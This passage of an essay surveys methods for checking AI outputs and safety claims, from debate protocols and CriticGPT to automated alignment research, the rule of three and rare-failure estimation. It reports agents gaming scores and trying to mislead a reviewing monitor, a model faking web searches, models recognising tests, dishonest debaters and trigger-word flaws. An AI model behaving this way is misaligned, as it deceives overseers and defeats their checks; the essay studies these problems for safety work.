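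One of these mistakes was in a program that should only open files inside a folder called "safedir". The program checked whether a file's path began with the folder's name, so it would also accept files in a folder called "safedir2". A programmer can confirm this by creating a folder with that name and trying to open a file in it.

CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who used it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their checking helped. But raters agreed with one another less when they judged critiques with no description of a known bug to refer to. McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims. This is some evidence that confirming a reported flaw isn't always easy.

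Newer experiments have mostly tested debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 and asked them to judge factual claims about it. Debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI model reduced it by 1.3%.

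*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found a larger gain for human judges, from 41.3% to 57.6% correct. This gain is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.028), but the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Accuracy on related topics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but there was no statistical evidence of an improvement (p = 1.0). Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be chance (p = 0.068).

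These results suggest that people often judge better when they hear both sides, but not well enough to rely on for a dangerous system. Help may also improve their judgment less when they already expect the AI to be right. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which human judges were hard to help if they could see the output of a system they knew was usually correct.

The judge's task also gets harder as the system becomes more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared four games in which a weaker AI oversees a stronger one. Debate gave the overseer the best chance of success for a given gap in ability, but the success rate fell in every game as the overseen system became stronger.

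### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can locate

In theory, debate can settle much harder questions than a judge could answer alone, including whether a flaw is absent. If one debater claims that no input makes a system fail, the other can refute the claim by naming one that does. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge with limited power can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes both NP and co-NP. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the number of bits of the debate the judge needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's size.

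Real debaters have limited computing power, so they may fail to name a bad input even when one exists. Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano describe a general form of this problem in *Debate update*. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could locate the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

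A debater may know that an argument contains a flaw but be unable to find it. For example, efficient tests can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number is prime, and argue that it has no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but can't say which without knowing where a factor lies, and no computer today can factor a well-chosen large number. If the dishonest debater keeps splitting each range, almost every statement the judge examines will be true.

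The dishonest debater can do something similar on other topics by repeatedly choosing plausible sub-claims that are each about 50% likely to be true even if the main claim is false. After enough rounds, some of the sub-claims are probably false, but the debater doesn't know which ones and so can't reveal them under questioning.

A judge can't reject every long argument, because honest and dishonest ones can look alike. In one honest argument about physics, a diagram of less than half the steps had about 30 boxes. Judges would often have needed at least 99% confidence in a single step to favour the honest side. Even that much confidence in each step can leave the conclusion in doubt, because if 100 independent steps are each 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is only 37%.

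Nobody can point out the flaw in an obfuscated argument, so nobody can confirm it. This problem is different from the one that Christiano challenged Wentworth to find. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make its conclusion false. A long argument that an AI system is safe could fail both tests.

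### Asking for probabilities instead of the faulty step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the honest debater no longer has to locate the flaw. A debate under their rules works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true.
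3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She then splits that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a human judges the last sub-claim. Alice scores points for each error she identified, and larger errors earn more.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each sub-claim a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 1 point. She gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself, and Bob can still say that her main claim is false.

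The disadvantage is that Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by expressing doubt about many of their steps. An honest Alice therefore needs a stable argument. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where ρ (rho) measures the argument's stability. For example, suppose the claim is that a majority of studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ = 4.

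Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer its sub-claims. They also prove that an honest Bob with computing power comparable to Alice's can win on average against a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is unstable. The protocol therefore protects the judge from obfuscated arguments by rejecting every unstable argument, including correct ones. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors found and fixed.

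*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that works for the same kinds of problem. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses, or picks a sub-claim at random for further debate. If Alice falsely claims that two thirds of studies support her, Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a study that she has misrepresented. If she claims that 50 out of 99 support her, one misrepresented study could be enough to change the result, so Bob might have to check all 50. The protocol works on each individual question rather than only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

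This makes it hard to use debate to show that a system has no hidden flaw. If a developer splits "no input makes this model fail" into one sub-claim for each input, a single false sub-claim makes the whole claim false. With a million inputs, ρ is a million, and debate is no quicker than checking every input. The developer would need a different argument, perhaps one based on how the system works.

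A claim about the failure rate is much easier to debate. Suppose the developer claims that the model fails on fewer than 1% of the million inputs, and lists 0.1% of them as known failures. If the claim is false, at least another 0.9% of the inputs must be failures that the developer has listed as successes. A critic who checks the supposed successes at random will need at most about 111 attempts on average to find one, as long as people can recognise a failure.

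## Safety proposals that can be checked at once and those that cannot

A plan for making AI systems safe can also have a hidden flaw. Suppose a researcher proposes a training method to stop a chatbot from lying. The trained chatbot passes its tests, but it may have learned to avoid only the kinds of lies the tests cover. A developer who used the method on every later model would build the same flaw into all of them.

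A safety proposal is immediately verifiable if someone who doesn't trust its author can confirm now, at modest cost, that it works. Four conditions make this possible:

1. People agree on a measure of success.
2. The results are available now.
3. If the proposal fails, people can undo the damage.
4. Nobody is optimising the proposal to fool whoever judges it, and no training process is doing so either.

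A new spam filter can meet all four. A company can run it on last month's email, which staff have already sorted, and count the mistakes. If the filter does badly, the company keeps the old one. Spammers can't rewrite last month's email to get past it, although they will adapt once the filter is in use.

### Losing one condition at a time

Without an agreed measure, people can look at the same results and disagree about whether the proposal worked. For example, a developer might train a chatbot not to manipulate users. If the chatbot keeps urging a lonely user to call his family, some judges will find this kind and others will call it pressure. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls tasks without clear criteria fuzzy. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. People agree on whether a photo shows a bus, even if they can't write down a rule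 for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically wrong.

Delayed results are a problem even when the measure is clear. A developer might claim that a model trained to be honest will stay honest through another year of training on other tasks. Even if everyone accepts the same honesty test, no one can run it on the resulting model until that year of training is over.

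If a failure can't be undone, people can't safely learn from it. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea, and the mistake did little harm in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone notices the error. For example, a developer could test a proposal to put an AI system in charge of its own security by trying it, but if the trial failed, the developer might be unable to end it.

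The fourth condition fails when developers reward a model for winning reviewers' approval. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people optimise for it. The model will learn to write safety plans that reviewers like. Many of its mistakes will disappear, but those that remain will mostly be ones that reviewers don't notice. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

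### Three proposals compared

The conditions give different results for three common kinds of proposal.

| Condition | A training method scored on a benchmark | A monitoring tool tested on planted cases | A claim that a method will work on models more capable than any yet built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed measure | Yes, the score | Yes, the share of planted cases caught and the number of false alarms | No, people disagree about which of today's tests are relevant |
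| Results now | Yes | Yes for planted cases, no for natural ones | No |
| Failure can be undone | Yes, by discarding the trained model | Yes during the test, perhaps not once people rely on the tool | Perhaps not |
| Nobody optimising to fool the judge | Only if the method's author can't tune it to the test questions | Yes, unless developers train models to avoid its alarms | Uncertain, since the model itself may try |

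The benchmark comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but it shows only whether the method raises the score. The developer also wants to know whether the model will be honest with customers, and how well the score indicates that depends on how closely the benchmark resembles their conversations.

A monitoring tool has a similar limit. If it flags 90 out of 100 planted attempts to steal passwords, it will probably catch other thefts like them, but a natural theft may look different. The tool may also become less reliable if developers use its alarms in training. In *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), MIRI's founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

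Anyone who claims that a method will work on future models has to combine indirect evidence. Researchers might test the method on several sizes of model and study models with planted flaws. Bowkis and colleagues warn that such studies can all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing a flaw. The chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but could be as high as 50% if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

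### Leike's case for delegating the research

Jan Leike, who now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wants AI to do much of the research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. His post *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) argues that people only need to build a system that helps them find better alignment techniques, and don't have to solve the whole problem themselves.

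This plan works only if people can tell good research from bad. In his 2023 talk, Leike argued that they can, because alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He added that if this is false, human researchers with good ideas would also struggle to convince colleagues who hadn't thought of them. But he conceded that AI might produce proposals that look good but have flaws people can't find, and that it is hard to know which proposals people can evaluate.

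A critic argued in the comments under *A minimal viable product for alignment* that rewarding proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. A more optimistic commenter replied that this matters less in fields such as mathematics, where evaluating work is much easier than producing it, and that alignment seems to be somewhere in the middle. The critic answered that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have robust definitions of what they study, and that alignment researchers lack an agreed measure because they don't yet have such definitions.

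Another commenter illustrated the worry with made-up numbers. Suppose 2^200 possible texts look like promising proposals to a reviewer, but only 2^100 of them would work. A promising text picked at random would then have about a 1 in 10^30 chance of working. Longer review would remove some of the bad proposals, but most of the remaining proposals would still be bad.

The optimist objected that the counting argument applies equally to human proposals. It is also weak evidence of how often a real author is right, since neither people nor AI systems pick texts at random. The optimist suggested imagining clever employees with no conscience instead. They could easily fool a reviewer who spends only a few minutes on their work. If well-informed critics studied it at length, the employees might soon find it easier to do good work than to fake it. This comparison seems a better guide, but it depends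 on the critics being able to keep up with the author.

The commenters also disagreed about cryptography. The optimist thought that recognising a good encryption system is obviously easier than inventing one. A sceptic pointed to AES, a widely used encryption standard. Researchers spent years discovering the kinds of attack a good system must resist, and the sceptic guessed that designing AES took only about a tenth as much effort. Nobody can yet prove that AES is secure. Evaluating a new system may look easy today only because earlier researchers learned what to check.

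In his reply, Leike separated two versions of his claim. He thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal by themselves, though he didn't rule it out for the earliest useful systems. He was fairly optimistic that people with AI assistants could evaluate proposals better than they could produce them. The experiments with AI critics in the previous section support him to some extent, but those critics were looking for bugs in code and mistakes in summaries, and a flaw in an alignment proposal may be much harder to explain.

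### Yudkowsky's case against checking

Yudkowsky argues that checking can't make the most important AI outputs safe to use. He is concerned with pivotal acts, meaning actions powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. His argument in *AGI Ruin* is roughly this:

1. If people can't carry out a pivotal act today, a plan for one has to use facts that the AI has discovered and they haven't.
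2. The plan takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand.
3. They therefore can't work out everything the plan will do before they carry it out.
4. If they could, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that field.

He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and safe to use only because somebody checked it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

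Even if this claim is true, people could still check some of what a powerful AI produces. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line even if no human could have found it. Yudkowsky compares the problem to showing people in the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why cold air comes out, because they don't know the relevant physics. They could build one and feel the cold air, but they couldn't tell from the design whether the coolant was poisonous.

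People can test part of an alignment proposal right away, for example by trying a new training method on a small model and seeing whether the model lies less. But if the method is meant to keep a far more capable model under control, they may discover its hidden flaw only by relying on it.

Leike expects developers to have many chances to learn. Successive models have improved more gradually than some people feared, and he argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can improve their safeguards as the models improve. Yudkowsky fears that there won't be enough time to do this before AGI. They disagree about whether a safety method's flaws will appear while models are still too weak to stop people from correcting them. If a flaw appears only in a model that can prevent its own correction, the method's earlier successes won't have revealed it.

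The optimistic commenter on Leike's post also found Yudkowsky's view poorly explained. Yudkowsky expects that any AI smart enough to help with alignment will already be trying to kill people. The commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had once expected language understanding to be very hard for AI, and that language models had since learned it without becoming able to kill everyone. This is a reason to doubt his predictions about the order in which abilities appear, but it doesn't answer his argument about plans that people can't understand.

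### Carlsmith's division of alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. Some projects try to raise an agreed number, such as a benchmark score. Others resemble ordinary experimental science, where people have to interpret the results but can run another experiment if they disagree. Carlsmith calls research conceptual if neither experiments nor formal methods help much in evaluating it. Arguments about what a superintelligent AI would want are close to what he means. Einstein's theory of relativity took great conceptual insight but doesn't count, because people could test its predictions.

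Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental work, because people have a decent record of evaluating experimental science and companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have good reason to solve any remaining problems. AI researchers could also run many experiments on evaluation itself, such as testing methods for detecting deception, which would help people judge harder research later. He thinks this may be enough to build AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, without relying on major conceptual advances that people can't test.

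Carlsmith is less confident about research that resembles philosophy or forecasting. He also doubts that AI assistance can always make up for a lack of expertise. For example, it seems hard to help average online workers evaluate new research in string theory. People can evaluate both the research itself and the process that produced it, including the AI and its training, but an AI that was deliberately deceiving them could interfere with both kinds of evaluation.

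### Anthropic's automated researchers

AI systems can already do some of the research that is easiest to score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reported that AI agents outperformed human researchers on the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested similar agents on ten failures that already had public benchmarks.

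| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that has been disguised to get past its training |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in a document or other data |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
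| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Satisfies a measure of the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the relevant literature, proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result, and the copies shared their findings. They weren't allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers.

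Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score of 1 each method closed, using the formula (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). A method that raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap. They combined the results from the three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 60%. They also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

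Anthropic reports that the AI agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. To compare these methods with human work, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years of experience in AI safety, to propose their own. The researchers had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The AI agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

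This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could try about 150 methods for each failure and keep the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which human result they are compared with. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and six human researchers averaged 20%, but Anthropic reports that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

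### Learning the measure instead of the behaviour

A method that an agent has tuned to a benchmark may improve the score without fixing the failure. A model could learn, for instance, to give honest answers only to questions phrased like the ones in an honesty benchmark. Chen and colleagues used several checks against this:

- The agents knew which benchmarks they had to improve but never saw the test questions.
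- An additional benchmark for each failure stayed hidden from the agents.
- Petri, the automated testing tool described earlier, tried the trained models in conversations of up to five turns.
- The researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- A monitoring model read the code for every method before it ran and rejected those that broke the rules.

The highest-scoring method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Tests with Petri also showed less of the target behaviour in almost every comparison, and the gains held on the larger models. Petri is the stronger test here because Chen and colleagues had used the hidden benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test further. When they let agents optimise for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The objection is therefore correct about a single measure,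 but using several different ones helped.

A review of all 1,601 methods found that agents had cheated in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Others copied a benchmark's format or tried to mislead the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents and the model that reviewed them were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they could have had the same blind spots.

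Cheating may also be hard for people to spot. Arcadia Impact's *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes runs that each produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read through the logs often drew wrong conclusions. The models sometimes cheated openly to raise a score, and sometimes misunderstood what the score was meant to measure.

Chen and colleagues also tried a small version of the harder problem, improving a model more capable than the one doing the research. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65% of the gap on a Petri test, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet was trying to improve the Petri score itself this time. The two models are also close in ability, so the result gives little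 evidence about improving a model far more capable than its researcher.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner were more confident in the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. They later dropped "reliably" from the title and wrote that benchmarks or evaluations chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide this. The new wording is more accurate, because people still choose the benchmarks and AI models grade some of the answers.

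The agents can work only on failures that someone has learned to measure, which excludes new or very rare ones. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the methods damage abilities outside the three areas they checked. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for several days, so testing one proposed fix could take longer than the agents' entire two-day search.

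## What a clean test record shows

Testers who look for an unknown flaw often finish without seeing a failure. This result puts a likely upper limit on how often the system fails, but it doesn't prove that the system never fails.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of all sessions. Testers then need ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this is about 3/p tests. If n tests are all clean, the testers can therefore reject any failure rate above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

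Anthropic runs 2,300 sessions on each model in its main alignment audit, according to *Automated Behavioral Audit*. If a model deletes a user's files to hide a mistake in none of those sessions, the rule of three implies that it could still do so in up to about 1 session in 770. With ten million customer sessions a day, that rate would mean about 13,000 deletions a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 2,300 sessions are too few to tell.

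### When the rule of three applies

The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Anthropic's 2,300 sessions come from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, with two sessions for each. If a model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the second session adds no information, so the sessions count as only about 1,150 tests and the limit rises to about 1 in 380.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. They usually aren't, because people write them to provoke failures. Anthropic advises caution about the failure rates in some of its own case studies because its researchers were looking for interesting failures and often tailored details to the models they were testing. If one model fails less often than another, the reason may be that the researchers didn't find the set-up most likely to make it fail.

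An unrepresentative set of tests can also make a clean record worthless. If only a certain type of log file triggers the flaw and none of the scenarios include it, testers could run the scenarios a million times without seeing the flaw. Models may recognise tests more often than researchers believe, as Anthropic acknowledges in a risk report that Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

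Somebody also has to notice the failures. If the judge overlooks half of them, the limit doubles.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Aviation engineers have faced this problem with the most critical aircraft systems, for which a common target is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, concluded that statistical testing can't establish such reliability in any practical amount of time.

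They also considered a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write several versions of a program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But engineers would have to show that the failures are independent, and for such rare events this would again take far too much testing. A developer who relies on several AI models to catch one another's failures has the same problem.

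Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described the limit differently in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for t hours without failing, and the testers began with no reason to favour one failure rate over another, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 clean hours, the program has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failing and a 10% chance of running for another 9,000. To be more confident, the testers need other evidence that the program is reliable.

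Developers can run thousands of tests at once, but customers also use thousands of copies of the system at once. To show with 95% confidence that a service with ten million sessions a day will average at most one failure a day, a developer needs 30 million test sessions without a failure, which equals three days of use. To show that it will average at most one failure a year, the developer needs about 11 billion, which equals three years of use, and a person or program has to judge every session. Dorman and Gillman (*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 2026) therefore expect some events that nobody observed during development to become prominent in deployment.

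### Rerunning real conversations

Developers can at least make their tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they did this at OpenAI:

1. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and removed identifying details.
2. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
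3. The new model wrote the next reply.
4. An automated audit looked for new kinds of misbehaviour, and another model counted how often each known kind occurred.
5. After the release, the researchers counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations and compared the rates with their predictions.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The baseline was an existing OpenAI test made up of prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, and the existing test did so in 7. The simulation's predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

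For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's (p = 0.66). That assumption works well when rates change little, and about half of them changed by less than a factor of 1.5. The simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed more. A developer checking whether a new model is worse than the last one is mostly interested in these larger changes.

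The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the simulated and real software.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find something new. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the developers had not anticipated it. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and found that their audit would have revealed the behaviour in advance. They consider this limited evidence because it involves only one fairly common behaviour.

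Agents are harder to simulate. A new model may issue commands that the old one didn't, and running them on live systems could cause the harm researchers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the results of these commands. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past results and read-only access to network services. They asked a third model to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the simulator had none of this help, the rate was 11.6%.

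Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent OpenAI data. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough for a sceptic to check roughly how common a known problem is.

The method is much less useful for rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Samples of real conversations can also miss rare failures. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour in a sample of about 700,000 conversations. They calculated that this ruled out only new kinds that occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

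The rule of three would give 1 in 233,000. Their limit is less strict because they assumed the audit would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviours. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with abilities that no earlier model had.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A prompt that has never produced a dangerous answer may still have some chance of producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these chances to predict failures in a larger deployment. They first estimate each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows a certain behaviour. They then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts.

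If p is the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, they expect −ln(−ln p) to rise linearly with ln n once n is large. This means that each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same proportion, which is a quarter in the made-up example below. A tester who had measured the first two rows could predict the other two.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Its logarithm (base 10) |
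|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | −4 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | −3 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 180 | −2.25 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 50 | −1.69 |

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set. They tried the method on prompts about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

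The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. But the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some predictions must have been very far off.

These experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a more realistic version, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective prompt would work in more than half of its attempts.

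The total risk can be high even when no single prompt is very dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing dangerous instructions, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

Jones and colleagues tested predictions for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test set, always with the same kind of prompt. They expect the method to work at larger scales but haven't shown this. Real users may also change their prompts once they learn what works.

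A flaw with a narrow trigger is harder to detect. Suppose a model writes honest reports except when a certain code word appears. Testers may see no sign of the flaw however many prompts they try without the word, and a trend line fitted to those results will not predict what the model does when someone uses the word.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Another approach, which statisticians call importance sampling, is to make a failure more common on purpose and correct for this afterwards. For example, the agent that looks after a company's computers might delete the backups only after some requests containing the word "purge", which appears in one request in a million. A tester writes 1,000 requests, half of them with the word, and the agent deletes the backups in 100 cases.

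Requests with the word are 500,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so each failure counts for 1/500,000. The estimated failure rate is 100 / 1,000 / 500,000, or one in five million. The tester would have needed about 15 million ordinary requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The difficulty with this method is finding out which requests to make more common.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this approach on three very small language models. They estimated how often a model given random text of a certain type would choose a particular fragment of text as the next one. The true probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They measured these by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each type of text, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

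"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activity. The better extrapolation method records the model's internal state on ordinary inputs and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real states into more than four billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of artificial states that would produce the rare output. Both approaches were better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the most accurate.

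Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling works only if the tester can find an input that causes the failure. They give the example of a model that calculates a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. In principle, a developer could learn that a failure is possible without finding an input that causes it. Sceptics would then have no failing input to rerun and would have to trust the estimation method.

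A later paper, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), reports weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and so wrongly estimates their probability as zero. Extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of rare events, because two uncorrelated parts of a model's internal state may still depend on each other. The paper instead divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, if a failure requires six steps in sequence, and one in ten of the remaining inputs passes each step, the overall probability of failure is one in a million.

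Other recent methods estimate how often a model will fail on a particular prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. Researchers collect harmful responses from the unsafe version, then correct for how likely the original model was to give them, a technique called importance sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also uses importance sampling over responses. The paper points out that if more than a billion people have agents running continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times.

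In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They start many responses, use the model's internal activity to judge which unfinished ones are most likely to end in failure, and spend more of the remaining computing time on those. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than ordinary sampling gives, on both small models and large modern ones.

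These methods are useful when testers suspect a particular prompt. They could show that a chatbot which refused a request for bomb-making instructions 1,000 times will comply about once in a million attempts. But testers still have to think of the prompt and define what counts as a failure.

### Choosing tests along the way

Testers rarely decide in advance which tests to run or when to stop. They try something, follow up whatever looks suspicious and stop when they run out of time or feel satisfied. This is a sensible way to look for flaws, but it breaks the assumptions behind the rule of three and most other statistical tests. For example, testers who recalculate an ordinary significance test after every result, and can continue indefinitely, will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

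*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that remains valid however testers choose their cases and whenever they stop. It defines a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a given share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The method tests two opposing claims: that the system has no such failure mode, and that the auditor (the person or program choosing the tests) will find one within a fixed number of cases and keep testing inputs on which the system does badly.

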